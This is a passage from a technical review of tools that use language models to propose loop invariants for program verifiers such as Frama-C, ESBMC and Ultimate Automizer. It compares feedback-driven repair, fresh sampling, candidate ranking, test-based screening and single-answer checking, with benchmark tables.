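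In the program with a and m, the model's proof started from its invariant that a lies between −(j − 1) and j − 1. It correctly noted that j > m when the loop ends, but then substituted j = m + 1 to conclude that a lies between −m and m. The translation contained the implication "if j > m, then j = m + 1", which Z3 found to be invalid, since j could also be m + 2. LORIS reported that "the condition (j>m) cannot derive (j==m+1)". The model then added j ≤ m + 1 and kept its other invariants unchanged, and verification succeeded.

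The false step led the model to the missing invariant, j ≤ m + 1. For integers, this bound and j > m together give j = m + 1. The model had used the bound in its proof but had not included it among the invariants, so Frama-C could not use it.

The researchers chose simple implications over a complete proof in a formal language such as Coq or Isabelle. Proofs that models write in these languages often fail for technical reasons, for example because the model supplies m = n where the prover requires n = m. Such errors don't show what is wrong with the invariant.

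LORIS also treats the conclusion of a false step as known in later steps. It therefore doesn't report every later step that depends on the same mistake, and it can find several independent errors in one proof.

### What LORIS achieved

The main test compared LORIS with LaM4Inv and Clause2Inv on 460 single-loop C programs, with five runs per program. Each run was limited to 600 seconds and 150,000 tokens. In the table, a program counts as solved if at least one run succeeded, and resource use is averaged over successful runs.

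| Model | Tool | Programs solved | Successful runs | Time | Input / output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | LORIS | 445 | 93.1% | 55.9 s | 8,296 / 2,738 |
| GPT-4.1 | LaM4Inv | 414 | 84.6% | 40.5 s | 4,477 / 666 |
| GPT-4.1 | Clause2Inv | 409 | 84.9% | 12.4 s | 2,344 / 406 |
| GPT-4o-mini | LORIS | 431 | 81.9% | 104.3 s | 14,302 / 5,161 |
| GPT-4o-mini | LaM4Inv | 397 | 76.0% | 47.0 s | 6,572 / 857 |
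| GPT-4o-mini | Clause2Inv | 408 | 82.6% | 20.8 s | 3,283 / 632 |

With GPT-4.1, LORIS used about four times as many tokens as Clause2Inv, though a successful run cost only about $0.04. Some of the difference is because LORIS's average includes harder programs that Clause2Inv did not solve.

LORIS had the highest share of successful runs with four of the five models, but not with GPT-4o-mini. Li and colleagues suggest that weaker models can produce the simple statements for Clause2Inv more consistently. LORIS still solved 23 more programs than Clause2Inv with GPT-4o-mini, so it was less reliable on the easier programs but solved more of the hard ones.

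Nonlinear programs were harder for all three tools. On a separate set of 50, LORIS succeeded in 83.2% of runs with GPT-4.1, compared with 76.0% for Clause2Inv and 38.8% for LaM4Inv.

With GPT-4.1, 1,259 of LORIS's 2,141 successful runs (58.8%) produced a proof at the first attempt, without feedback. The other 882 needed at least one round of repair. For 140 of the 445 programs, none of the five first answers was right, and LORIS found a proof only after repair.

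These figures show that repeated attempts with feedback help, but they do not isolate the effect of returning the false step. The experiments do not include a version of LORIS that returns only a counterexample or the name of the failed condition. LaM4Inv and Clause2Inv return counterexamples, but they also differ from LORIS in other ways.

The researchers also measured whether each repair brought the invariants closer to a correct answer. With GPT-4.1, this happened in 70.4% of rounds. The measure compares statements by their text, so it can miss equivalent ones that are written differently.

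Adding filtering to LORIS made little difference to its success rate. In this version, a bounded model checker collected the apparently valid parts of each answer after every round, as in LaM4Inv, and LORIS tried them together. With GPT-4.1, the share of successful runs rose from 93.1% to 93.6%. The collected parts completed the proof in 162 runs, but since the success rate rose so little, most of these runs would probably have succeeded later through further repair. With GPT-4.1-mini, filtering saved about a quarter of the tokens, although the average time rose slightly.

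LORIS is less useful when the model has misunderstood the program as a whole. One program has a branch that would reverse the sign of y but can never run. The branch requires y > 10w and z ≥ 100x, while z = 10w and y ≤ 100x always hold, so y would have to be greater than itself. GPT-4.1 assumed that y could become negative and kept repairing its invariants for that case. Correcting individual steps did not change this assumption.

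### When the translation is wrong

The translation in step 4 also comes from a language model, so it can be wrong. Li and colleagues checked 108 translated steps from ten runs by hand and found that 90 (83.3%) were correct. Some errors came from reading the program instruction x = x + 1 as an equation, which is never true. Others came from leaving out a fact that the original step relied on. Z3 tests each implication by itself, so it rejects "if j > m, then j = m + 1" even if the invariants include j ≤ m + 1.

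If a translation is wrong, LORIS may report an error in a sound step, which may lead the model to change a good invariant. It may also miss a real error, in which case its feedback includes little more than which condition failed. Either mistake can waste a round of repair, and enough wasted rounds can use up the time or token limit.

A mistake in the translated proof cannot make LORIS accept a false invariant. The proof affects only the text of the next prompt, and Frama-C checks the new invariants against the program without using the proof. Even if Z3 accepted every step of a mistaken proof, LORIS would accept the result only after Frama-C had proved all the conditions.

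### Repair or a fresh attempt?

A repair attempt uses a model call that could have produced a fresh answer, and its prompt is longer because it contains the failed answer and the error. A fair comparison therefore gives repair and fresh sampling the same amount of compute.

The evidence on repair for loop invariants is limited. The comparison in which Loopy gained 15 programs from repair held the number of completions fixed, but not the number of tokens. LORIS has no such comparison. Its successful runs with GPT-4.1 used about 11,000 tokens on average. The model could have generated many first answers with that many tokens, and those might have solved some of the 140 programs that needed repair.

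Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, made a more careful comparison using mathematical proofs in Lean, whose checker also accepts only valid proofs. They started from a failed proof of each problem and gave the model four further attempts. The table shows how many problems two models solved with different prompts.

| Information in the prompt | Qwen3.6-27B, of 167 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, of 137 |
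|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the failure | 45 | 34 |
| Error message | 41 | 30 |
| Failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| Failed proof and error message | 40 | 12 |
| Failed proof of another theorem | 42 | 33 |

Each model was much less successful when the prompt included its own failed proof, apparently because it tended to copy that proof. Qwen reproduced the failed proof in 16.6% of its attempts and DeepSeek-Prover in 60.8%. When the prompt instead included a failed proof of another theorem, the models reproduced their own failed proofs in less than 2% of attempts.

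The error message made up for the loss with Qwen but not with DeepSeek-Prover. Most of Qwen's recovery came from proofs written in obsolete Lean syntax, where the message identified the problem directly. Even with the error message, repair did no better than a fresh attempt.

Li and Li also let repair continue for up to 64 attempts on 11 problems per model. Qwen succeeded in 44.5% of runs with repair and 62.8% with fresh attempts, though with so few problems the difference could be due to chance. DeepSeek-Prover succeeded in 24.5% with repair and 75.3% with fresh attempts. Qwen's repair prompts averaged about 9,100 tokens because they contained earlier failures, while a fresh prompt had 115. When both methods had the same token budget, repair still showed no advantage.

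Results for ordinary programming are more favourable to repair. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) compared up to five rounds of repair with five independent samples on HumanEval, a set of Python exercises. Repair did at least as well with three of four models and used between 11% and 54% fewer tokens with all four. The fourth model, which has 8 billion parameters, did better with independent samples. The two methods also used different temperatures, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the error messages.

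Loop invariants may suit repair better than Lean proofs do. If the model copies a failed Lean proof, it fails again, but a copied set of invariants may need only one more statement, as in the program with a and m. Copying is still a reason to start with several fresh answers and filter them together. The tool can then use repair mainly for programs where the pool lacks a necessary statement, and keep the earlier candidates in case the model drops a useful one.

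## What checking costs and how to reduce verifier calls

Pooling, recombination and repair all prove more programs by checking more candidates. The added time depends on the verifier, because a single call can take a few hundredths of a second or several minutes.

### What counts as one call

The tools described so far count different things:

- A Z3 query tests one formula. In the tests by Chakraborty and colleagues, checking one candidate with Z3 took about 0.04 seconds on average.
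- A Frama-C run tests two conditions for each candidate in the file, as well as the target property. A pool of 60 candidates produces 121 conditions. With Loopy's limit of 3 seconds, a run could take six minutes if the solver worked through them one by one and timed out on all of them.
- An Ultimate Automizer query starts a search for any further invariants the proof needs, which can continue until the time limit. Quokka, the tool by Wei and colleagues, makes two such queries per candidate, with limits of up to 500 seconds.

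Call counts from different papers are not directly comparable. For example, LimICE averages 4.7 solver calls on linear problems, while Houdini needs at most n + 1 runs for n candidates, but each Houdini run checks all the remaining candidates.

### How many checks to expect

Suppose a tool samples and checks answers one at a time until it finds a correct one, and each answer has the same independent probability p of being correct. The first check fails with probability 1 − p, and the tool must then start over, so the expected number of checks, E, satisfies E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p. If 5% of answers are correct, the tool needs 20 checks on average.

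Using a benchmark's average success rate in this formula underestimates the number of checks needed. Suppose p is 50% for half the programs and 1% for the others. The average is 25.5%, which gives about four checks per program. The true average is 51 checks, because the easy programs need two each and the hard ones need 100.

Suppose a tool checks N existing candidates in random order and stops at the first correct one. If exactly one is correct, the tool makes (N + 1)/2 checks on average, or 10.5 for 20 candidates. If c candidates are correct, the average is (N + 1)/(c + 1), so three correct candidates among the 20 reduce it to 5.25. If none is correct, the tool makes all N checks whatever the order.

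### Ranking candidates with iRank

In 2023, Chakraborty and colleagues tried to improve on checking candidates in random order. Their tool, iRank, predicts which candidates are likely to pass and puts them first. They were also thinking of verifiers such as Dafny and F*, where a failed attempt can waste a person's time as well as computing time.

iRank uses embeddings, lists of numbers that a neural network computes from a text so that similar texts tend to get similar lists. It obtains one embedding for the problem and one for each candidate, containing 1,536 or 12,288 numbers depending on the embedding model. A small network with three layers then transforms them. If x′ is the transformed list for the problem and y′ the one for a candidate, the candidate's score is the absolute value of their cosine similarity:

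score = |x′ · y′| / (‖x′‖ ‖y′‖).

The score is 1 if the two lists point in the same or opposite directions and 0 if they are at right angles. Contrastive training adjusts the small network so that correct invariants score close to 1 and wrong ones close to 0.

Of the experiment's 940 problems, 541 fitted within the limit of 4,096 tokens for prompt and answer. The researchers sampled answers to each problem until one passed the check or ten minutes had elapsed. GPT-3.5 solved 250 problems and GPT-4 solved 188. These totals do not show which model was better, because access limits allowed GPT-4 only about a tenth as many samples.

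The researchers divided the problems into five parts and trained five rankers, a standard way to avoid testing a ranker on its own training problems. The table shows the correct invariant's position in each list. The iRank results use the larger embedding model.

| Model | Order | Mean rank | Median rank | In first place | In first ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Generation | 189.8 | 62 | 5.2% | 18.4% |
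| GPT-3.5 | Random | 95.4 | 31 | 8.0% | 25.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | iRank | 34.5 | 4 | 29.2% | 62.8% |
| GPT-4 | Generation | 39.2 | 9 | 17.6% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 | Random | 20.2 | 5 | 31.9% | 65.4% |
| GPT-4 | iRank | 12.0 | 2 | 44.7% | 81.9% |

Comparing iRank with the generation order exaggerates its benefit. Sampling stopped at the first success, so each list contains one correct invariant, in last place. Shuffling the list roughly halves the average number of checks without using any information about the candidates. In a random order of N candidates, the correct invariant has an expected rank of (N + 1)/2. This is 95.4 for GPT-3.5's average list, which matches the measured result. Compared with a random order, iRank reduced the correct invariant's mean rank from 95 to 34 for GPT-3.5 and from 20 to 12 for GPT-4.

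In one problem, a loop counts i from 0 to n, and each pass adds either 1 to a and 2 to b, or 2 to a and 1 to b. The goal is to prove that a + b = 3n. GPT-3.5's first correct invariant was its 145th candidate, and reranking with iRank moved it to 8th. GPT-4's first correct invariant, "i ≤ n and a + b = 3i", was its third candidate. iRank moved it to second, which is also its average position if the three candidates are ordered at random.

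The improvement depends on training. Without training, similarity between the embeddings gave mean ranks of 116 and 120 for GPT-3.5, worse than a random order. Some of the improvement may come from near-duplicate problems. The 940 problems appear to be the collection that Akhond and colleagues later used, which contains almost identical pairs. If one problem in a pair was in the training data and the other in the test data, iRank had already been trained on nearly the same answer.

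### Whether ranking saves time

Chakraborty and colleagues also measured the time per problem. These are the averages for GPT-3.5's candidates:

| Order | Embedding and ranking | Checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | none | 7.3 s | 7.3 s |
| Random | none | 3.7 s | 3.7 s |
| iRank, smaller embedding model | 1.4 s | 1.6 s | 3.0 s |
| iRank, larger embedding model | 9.6 s | 1.3 s | 10.9 s |

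The smaller embedding model saved 0.7 seconds compared with a random order. The larger one ranked the candidates slightly better but took about three times as long as a random order.

Ranking saves time only if it takes less time than the checks it avoids. Ranking with the smaller embedding model took 1.4 seconds and avoided about 57 checks, so it saves time if each check takes more than about 0.024 seconds. For the larger model, the threshold is about 0.16 seconds. With a Z3 check of 0.04 seconds, the smaller model therefore saves time and the larger one doesn't. If a check took one second, a random order would need about 95 seconds, and iRank would need about 40 with the smaller model or 44 with the larger.

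All these times are short compared with the ten minutes allowed for sampling. Chakraborty and colleagues assumed that model calls use almost no resources compared with checks, and they acknowledged that iRank might not reduce total resource use if that assumption was wrong.

Removing logically equivalent candidates also shortened the lists and lowered the mean rank from 95 to 65 in random order and from 39 to 19 with iRank and the smaller embedding model. But each comparison requires a Z3 call, and comparing 190 candidates in pairs takes up to 17,955 calls, far more than the shorter list saves. Removing exact textual copies requires no solver.

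Ranking doesn't increase the number of problems solved if a tool eventually checks every candidate. It would have saved no checks on the 291 problems for which GPT-3.5 generated no correct invariant. Ranking also can't replace the check, since iRank's first choice was wrong for 71% of GPT-3.5's lists and 55% of GPT-4's, even though every list contained a correct invariant. iRank's training also treats an answer with one wrong part as wrong, although Houdini could use the rest.

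### Screening out bad candidates before the proof

A fast test can discard some candidates before they reach the verifier. If the test takes s seconds per candidate and rejects a fraction r of them, and a full check takes v seconds, the average time per candidate changes from v to s + (1 − r)v, which is an improvement if s is less than rv. When a proof attempt takes a minute, for example, a one-second test saves time if it rejects more than one candidate in 60. The test should reject only candidates that are certainly wrong, because the verifier never runs on rejected candidates and so can't correct a wrong rejection.

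Syntax checks take the least computation. Before calling the verifier, Wei and colleagues reject expressions that would change a variable, such as "a += 1", and answers that are in the wrong format or for a location that does not exist. Clause2Inv and LimICE use stored counterexamples to reject candidates that are well formed but false, also before calling the verifier.

Another option is to run the program. Feng, Kurin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, describe LeetProof, a system that uses language models to turn a task description into a specification, a program with invariants and a proof. LeetProof relies on Velvet, a verifier inside the proof assistant Lean. Velvet programs are executable, so LeetProof can test invariants before trying to prove them:

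1. It generates random inputs and keeps those that satisfy the precondition.
2. It runs the program and evaluates every invariant on reaching the loop and after each pass.
3. It evaluates the postcondition on the result.
4. If a statement is false, it reports the statement and the input to the model, which revises its answer.

One of the programs decides whether an array is a rotated copy of a sorted array. It counts the "drops", the positions where the next element is smaller, treating the first element as the one after the last. A correct invariant is that the variable `drops` equals the number of drops among the first `i` positions. When the researchers changed "equals" to "is less than", the tests refuted it immediately. Whenever the program reaches the loop, both numbers start at 0, so the changed invariant is false whatever the array.

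Tests on real runs cannot show that a true candidate invariant is not inductive on its own, as with "y ≤ n" in the loop that moves x into y. LeetProof therefore also tests the verification conditions that Lean's automatic methods have not proved, and these tests can use states that the program never reaches, such as n = 5, x = 1, y = 5.

Some conditions are hard to test. For example, a test must check every element of an array to refute the claim that at least one is negative. LeetProof does this if it can derive a limit for the index, such as the length of the array.

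Feng and colleagues tested LeetProof with GPT-5.2 on 50 programming problems, with a budget of $5 per problem for writing and proving the program. It produced a program with invariants for 46 problems and completed the proof for 28 of them. A stronger prover, Aristotle, then completed the other 18, so all the programs and invariants that had passed the earlier checks were correct. When GPT-5.2 wrote programs directly in Lean, without Velvet or separate invariants, it completed 17 proofs within the same budget. The experiment did not include a version of LeetProof without random tests, so it does not show how much the tests contributed to the difference.

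LeetProof also tests the specification before it writes the program. For each example with a known output, it tests whether the input satisfies the precondition, whether the expected output satisfies the postcondition, and whether any other output does. It looks for other outputs by random sampling and by making small changes to the expected one, such as deleting an array element. For the program that recognises rotated arrays, one draft postcondition required only that, if the result is true, the array is a rotated sorted array. This draft failed the tests because a program that always returns false would satisfy it.

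Feng and colleagues applied these tests to VERINA, a benchmark of 189 tasks with specifications in Lean. The tests found 13 faulty specifications in 9 minutes. Checking with Aristotle took about 8 hours and brought the total to 16. Aristotle had a harder task, since it tried to prove that LeetProof's specifications were equivalent to those in the benchmark. Heavy demand for Aristotle also caused long waits, so the difference in computing time may be smaller than the difference in elapsed time.

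Tests can also miss errors that occur only on unusual inputs. Three of LeetProof's own specifications for VERINA had such errors, and none of the generated examples covered those inputs.

### Calling the model only when simpler methods fail

A tool can also avoid model calls by trying simple candidates first. Pirzada, Parsert and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification*, built VerIbmc on this principle, using the verifier ESBMC and language models that run on a local server:

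1. ESBMC tries to verify the program without added invariants. If it proves or refutes the target property, VerIbmc stops.
2. VerIbmc generates comparisons between variables and between variables and constants. ESBMC tests each one separately, then uses all the inductive ones together to try to prove the target property.
3. If that fails, VerIbmc prompts the model. It first tries the whole answer, then splits it into parts and adds the inductive ones to those already found.

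The number of comparisons in step 2 is at most

6(|V|² + |V| · |C|),

where |V| is the number of variables, |C| is the number of constants, and 6 is the number of comparison operators. A loop with ten variables and five constants gives at most 900 candidates.

Loopy needed four rounds of repair for a loop in which x counts up from 1 until it exceeds 10, each pass sets y to 10 − x, and the goal is y < 10. With two variables and the constants 0, 1 and 10, the formula gives 60 candidates. Some of these aren't useful because they compare a variable with itself or are duplicates, such as "x < y" and "y > x".

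ESBMC found that x ≥ 0 and x ≥ 1 were inductive, but neither constrains y. In the paper's illustration, the model then proposes "y = 0 and (x = 1 or y + x = 11)". Here y = 0 can be false on entry because y starts with an arbitrary value, but the part in parentheses is inductive. When the loop ends, x is at least 11, so y + x = 11 makes y at most 0 and the proof succeeds.

Because ESBMC tests each part separately, this filter is weaker than Houdini, which can keep parts that are inductive only together.

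Pirzada and colleagues tested VerIbmc on 499 C programs, after excluding 21 that inevitably overflow, with a limit of 600 seconds per program. The table shows what was needed to solve them. Its last two rows combine the results of five models and several prompting methods.

| What solved the program | Programs |
|---|---|
| ESBMC alone | 114 |
| Generated comparisons | 75 |
| Language model | 248 |
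| Nothing | 62 |

VerIbmc therefore solved 189 of the 437 programs without calling a model. Three of the 114 in the first row depend on treating integers as unlimited in size.

The models might have been able to solve the 75 programs in the second row themselves. The strongest one, GPT-OSS-120B, solved 303 programs when VerIbmc skipped step 2 and accepted only whole answers. With the full method, the total was also 303, of which the model solved 228 and the generated comparisons solved 75. With the weakest model, Llama-3.1-8B, the full method solved 36 more programs than the simpler version, though some of that gain may come from splitting the answers, which the simpler version also skipped. The full method also had an advantage because its reported result was the best of three runs, while the simpler version was run only once.

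Pirzada and colleagues describe the time for the extra checks as negligible compared with the time the model takes. But the full method took 32.2 hours in total across all five models, only slightly less than the 33.1 hours for the simpler version. With GPT-OSS-120B it was slower, taking 5.2 hours instead of 4.7. Making fewer model calls is a clearer advantage when each call costs money or sends confidential code to another company.

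Stopping earlier can also save model calls. Of the programs GPT-OSS-120B solved with the full method, it solved 83% with its first answer and nearly all the rest within ten further rounds. Of the programs Llama-3.1-8B solved, it solved only 26% with its first answer, and more than a quarter took over 20 further rounds. A single limit for all models would therefore stop some too early or let others continue for too long.

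### Whether the model or the verifier costs more

When checks are short, the language model usually takes more time than the verifier. On average, 120 of Loopy's 186 seconds per program went to the language model. LimICE averaged 15.2 seconds per solved linear problem, while ICE-DT-Interval, which learns decision trees without a language model, averaged 3.5. Fan and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to communication with the model, although LimICE also solved more problems (349 compared with 263), including harder ones.

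When the verifier has to search for a proof, it can take far longer than the model. In the tests by Wei and colleagues, GPT-5.2 needed about 1.1 seconds to write an invariant, while the average total time per program was 22 seconds with a 60-second limit and 105 seconds with a 500-second limit. Programs that reached the limit account for most of the total time. With the longer limit, 156 of the 866 programs remained unsolved. If each of these counts as 500 seconds, as the averages for the weaker tools suggest, they contribute about 90 of the 105 seconds.

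Raising the time limit from 60 to 500 seconds increased the number of solved programs from 681 to 710. This took about 20 more hours in total, or 41 minutes for each additional program solved. With a slow verifier, it therefore makes sense to try every program with a short limit first, and to screen or rank further candidates before using the long limit. With a fast verifier, the model's time matters more, so the tool should try generated comparisons first and filter the answers it already has before requesting new ones.

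## Checking each answer directly as models improve

Filtering, recombination and repair are all meant to rescue failed answers, so they may matter less as models improve and fail less often. In *InvBench*, Wei, Suresh and colleagues (2025) tested several older tools and found that they had no general advantage over Ultimate Automizer, which uses no language model. They revised the paper in April 2026 and renamed it *Quokka*. The tool they describe takes one invariant from the model and checks it, without filtering, recombination or a second attempt. They argue that capable models no longer need these extra steps.

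Quokka still verifies every answer. Both sides accept only invariants that a verifier has proved, so their dispute is about how many programs a tool can prove.

### Two queries for each answer

Quokka gives the model a C program with numbered lines and a list of places for an invariant, one at the start of each loop. The model chooses one place and writes one condition. Quokka then sends two queries to Ultimate Automizer, which run in parallel:

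- Is the candidate true every time execution reaches that place?
- Does the target property hold if the verifier assumes the candidate there?

For the second query, Quokka, like Lemur, inserts an instruction that stops any execution in which the candidate is false. It combines the two answers as follows:

| Is the candidate an invariant? | Does the target follow? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Any answer | Refuted | Target refuted |
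| Proved | Proved | Target proved |
| Proved | Unknown | Unknown |
| Refuted or unknown | Proved or unknown | Unknown |

In an example from Wei and colleagues, the target is x ≠ 145. The candidate "x > 0" is true but does not exclude 145, while "x leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7" excludes it because 145 leaves remainder 5.

The first query requires less from the model than Frama-C does. For the loop that moves x into y, Frama-C accepts "y ≤ n" only if the answer also contains a statement such as "x + y = n". Automizer can search for the missing statement itself, so the candidate does not have to be inductive. The verifier can therefore supply some of the statements that Houdini needs from pooled answers.

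### Why the result can be trusted

If both queries return "proved", the target property holds. The first result means that the candidate is true in every execution, so the inserted instruction never stops an execution. The second result therefore covers every execution of the original program.

A refutation is reliable even if the candidate is false, because the inserted instruction can only cut executions short, so any violation the verifier finds also occurs in the original program. Suppose a loop starts with x = 3 and adds 7 on each pass without end, and the target is x ≠ 80. The candidate "x ≤ 100" is false because x eventually exceeds 100. But x reaches 80 after 11 passes, before the inserted instruction stops the execution, so the verifier refutes the target. The original program violates the target after the same 11 passes.

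As with Lemur, a proof of the target under a false assumption does not count, because the first query must prove the candidate without assuming it.

These arguments need the verifier to be sound, but it need not be complete.

### What one answer adds

The revised study tests one answer for each of 866 C programs. The number of valid invariants ranges from 342 for Llama-3.1-8B to 710 for GPT-5.2. With a limit of 60 seconds, however, no model's answers lead to proofs of more than 21 programs that Automizer cannot prove alone in the same time. With 500 seconds, they add only one.

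The two measures are only loosely related in the results for GPT-5.2 with different prompts. "Added" is the number of programs that Automizer did not solve without the invariant.

| Prompt | Valid invariants | Solved in 60 s | Added | Solved in 500 s | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain reasoning first | 639 | 609 | 18 | 638 | 2 |
| Standard | 710 | 681 | 21 | 710 | 1 |
| Two worked examples | 764 | 730 | 20 | 763 | 2 |
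| Four worked examples | 756 | 721 | 20 | 754 | 0 |

A prompt with two worked examples produced 54 more valid invariants than the standard prompt, but it added one fewer solved program at the 60-second limit and one more at the 500-second limit. Automizer could have solved most of the programs in the "solved" columns without help. In principle, the candidate "true" would pass the first query immediately and leave Automizer with the original problem, and the program would still count as solved if Automizer then finished in time.

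The choice of programs also limits the possible gain. Wei and colleagues focused on programs that Automizer can solve within the time budget, because they wanted to measure how much an invariant speeds it up. A long time limit therefore left few additional programs to solve. The gain of 21 programs with a 60-second limit is mainly evidence of faster proofs, and the gain of one program with a 500-second limit is weak evidence about whether models can help with programs that Automizer cannot solve.

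The choice of programs may not be the whole explanation. When ESBMC replaced Automizer as the verifier, GPT-5.2's answers added 30 programs at 60 seconds and again only one at 500 seconds.

### Why validity is not enough

An invariant saves Automizer time only if it divides the work between the two queries. If it repeats the target property, the second query is trivial but the first is the original problem. An invariant that is obviously true but irrelevant to that property makes the first query easy and leaves the original problem to the second.

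Wei and colleagues examined 50 cases in which verification timed out:

| Kind of case | Number |
|---|---|
| Invariant repeated or nearly repeated the target | 23 |
| Invariant was trivial | 9 |
| Invariant was wrong | 7 |
| Target property was false | 6 |
| Invariant was strong | 5 |

Deleting wrong statements could have helped in at most 7 of these cases. In 32 others, the invariant repeated the target or was trivial. For the 6 programs with a false target, no valid invariant could have led to a proof, so the tool had to find the violation.

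One program adds up whole numbers, and its target is y² − 2x + y = 0. The model proposed x = y(y + 1)/2, which is the same equation rearranged. Another program keeps a sum of fifth powers in x, while c and y both count the passes through the loop. The model proposed c = y, which is true but leaves out x, the variable that makes the target hard to prove.

Automizer could not prove even c = y within the time limit. Both variables start at 0 and increase by 1 on each pass, so the entry and preservation checks take one line of arithmetic each. A tool that checks only these two conditions, such as Frama-C, should handle them easily. Automizer instead treats the candidate as a new assertion and searches for a proof, apparently without establishing in time that the candidate is already inductive. Some of the timeouts may therefore be due to how Quokka uses the verifier, as well as to what the model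 wrote.

A larger count supports the same conclusion. Of 546 failures with GPT-5.2, the verifier refuted the invariant in only 56. It ran out of time on the invariant in 230 cases, on the target in 139 and on both in 121. These failures outnumber the 185 programs that remained unsolved at 60 seconds, so the count must use a stricter time limit. That limit is probably the time Automizer alone needed for each program, which was the limit in the first version of the study.

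In *Not All Invariants Are Equal*, Pinto, Elboher and colleagues (2026) applied the same two queries to 123 hard cases. Automizer took at least 15 seconds on most of them and timed out on 20. GPT-5.2 produced a valid invariant in 72.4% of cases but made verification faster in only 37.1%. In each of three runs, it solved two or three of the 20 cases that had timed out.

Their example of a strong invariant comes from a loop that starts with x = 0 and y = 100. Each pass adds 3 to x and subtracts 5 from y until y is 0 or less, and the goal is to prove that x > y when the loop ends. Automizer's own invariant listed 21 cases joined by "or". A language model reduced them to 5x + 3y = 300. Each pass adds 15 to 5x and subtracts 15 from 3y, so the equation remains true. When the loop ends, y is at most 0, so x must be at least 60 and is therefore greater than y. Verification took half as long with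 the equation.

### More answers and better training

Sampling several answers helps Quokka's method too. In the first version of the study, Wei and colleagues drew 16 answers per program, removed duplicates, checked the rest in parallel and kept whichever finished first. They tested this on 113 programs that Automizer solves within 30 seconds and 113 that take it between 30 and 600 seconds.

| Model, easier programs | Valid, 1 answer | Valid, 16 answers | Faster, 1 answer | Faster, 16 answers |
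|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 39.8% | 50.4% | 28.3% | 35.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.6% | 37.2% | 8.8% | 23.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.0% | 36.3% | 8.8% | 22.1% |

The shares of valid invariants are low partly because the verifier had only as much time as Automizer had needed for the original program. On the harder half, 16 answers from Sonnet 4 sped up 3 of 113 programs (2.7%), while a single answer sped up 1. The times also don't account for the computing resources used to run up to 32 queries at once.

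This checks each answer as a whole, with more samples. It does not combine two incomplete answers, so it cannot show how many more programs pooling would have solved.

The researchers also fine-tuned models on 3,589 programs written by GPT-4o, paired with invariants that Automizer had found. Fine-tuning raised the share of easier programs for which Qwen3-Coder-480B sped up verification from 8.0% to 29.2%, but it produced no improvement on the harder programs. When the researchers gave Automizer its own invariants for 100 training programs, it ran 1.86 times as fast on average, which shows that strong invariants can help.

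Pinto and colleagues suspected the training data was the problem, because Automizer's raw invariants are long and full of redundant conditions. One contained 75 statements joined by "and". Fine-tuning the small model Qwen3-4B on raw invariants reduced its share of valid invariants on easy cases from 42.3% to 26.9%.

They therefore removed redundant syntax, had a language model propose shorter versions, and kept only those the verifier proved valid and sufficient. On the 123 hard cases, training on this data raised Qwen3-4B's share of valid invariants from 22.8% to 44.4% and its share of faster proofs from 11.1% to 24.7%.

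After the same training, a larger version, Qwen3-14B, produced valid invariants 43.4% of the time, compared with 72.4% for GPT-5.2. But the two models saved nearly the same amount of time when Automizer also ran alone in parallel and the first result counted. Verification then took 162.9 seconds on average with Qwen3-14B and 163.4 with GPT-5.2, compared with 193 for Automizer by itself.

### Were the older tools tested fairly?

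The first version of the study compared Automizer with Loopy, LaM4Inv and Lemur. The table shows how many of the 113 harder programs each tool solved within different limits.

| Tool | 10 s | 100 s | 300 s | 600 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaM4Inv | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Loopy | 0 | 2 | 18 | 50 |
| Lemur | 32 | 71 | 73 | 73 |
| Ultimate Automizer | 0 | 73 | 95 | 113 |

Automizer solved none of the programs in this half within 30 seconds and all 113 within 600 because the half contains only programs that had taken it between 30 and 600 seconds. This means no other tool could have beaten it at 600 seconds. The same is true of the easier half, which consists of the 113 programs Automizer had solved within 30 seconds. Lemur solved 55 of those, and the other two tools solved none.

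Time limits explain much of Loopy's result. In its developers' timing test, the language model alone took 120 seconds per program, so Loopy could hardly solve one within 30 seconds. Its score on the harder programs was still rising steeply when the test ended. On its own set of 469 programs, Loopy solved 133 within 100 seconds and 403 within 600, close to Automizer's 413.

LaM4Inv's score of zero is probably due more to preparation than to recombination. Wei and colleagues found that the tool failed on some programs from outside its own test set, apparently because they needed preprocessing that its documentation does not describe. LaM4Inv's developers did not reply to their questions. LaM4Inv and Automizer each solved 299 of the 316 programs in LaM4Inv's own test set, but Automizer did so within 10 seconds.

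The programs also differed from those the older tools were built for. They averaged 62 lines in the harder half, compared with 22 to 27 in the older test sets, and many contained several loops, functions, arrays or pointers. It is fair to criticize the older tests for using shorter, simpler programs, but this doesn't show that filtering is useless on longer ones.

Changing only the base verifier makes a large difference. Under Quokka's method, GPT-5.2 produced 710 valid invariants with Automizer and 455 with ESBMC. Loopy relies on Frama-C and LaM4Inv on ESBMC, so comparing either tool with an Automizer-based one mixes the effect of the method with that of the verifier.

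Lemur also uses Automizer, so it is a better comparison. In the revised study, Quokka solved 353 programs that Lemur did not. Wei and colleagues attribute this to Quokka's parallel queries, a prompt that makes the model commit to one invariant, and the lack of repeated repairs. Lemur tries candidates one after another, with 30 seconds for each check, and its logs contained execution failures.

But a single answer added at most 21 programs to Automizer's own total, so Automizer could solve at least 332 of the 353 alone. Lemur's search therefore mostly lost time on programs that needed no model. The researchers also note that 129 of the 353 contain several loops, and suggest that Lemur has too many places to try in such programs. Without knowing how common these programs are in the whole benchmark, we cannot tell whether the figure supports that explanation.

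Lemur did better than single answers on the harder programs. It solved 32 of the 113 within 10 seconds, while single answers from the seven models in the first version sped up at most one. Lemur also solved 12 of 50 further programs that Automizer had failed to solve in 600 seconds. Quokka was not tested on those 50, so it is unclear whether one answer from a newer model would have been enough.

### What supporters of filtering and repair can answer

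Kamath and colleagues built Loopy on the observation that models are better at producing the parts of an invariant than a complete one. Wu and colleagues similarly assumed for LaM4Inv that several answers together usually contain all the necessary statements, even if no single answer does. These observations might not hold for stronger models, but the evidence so far is mixed.

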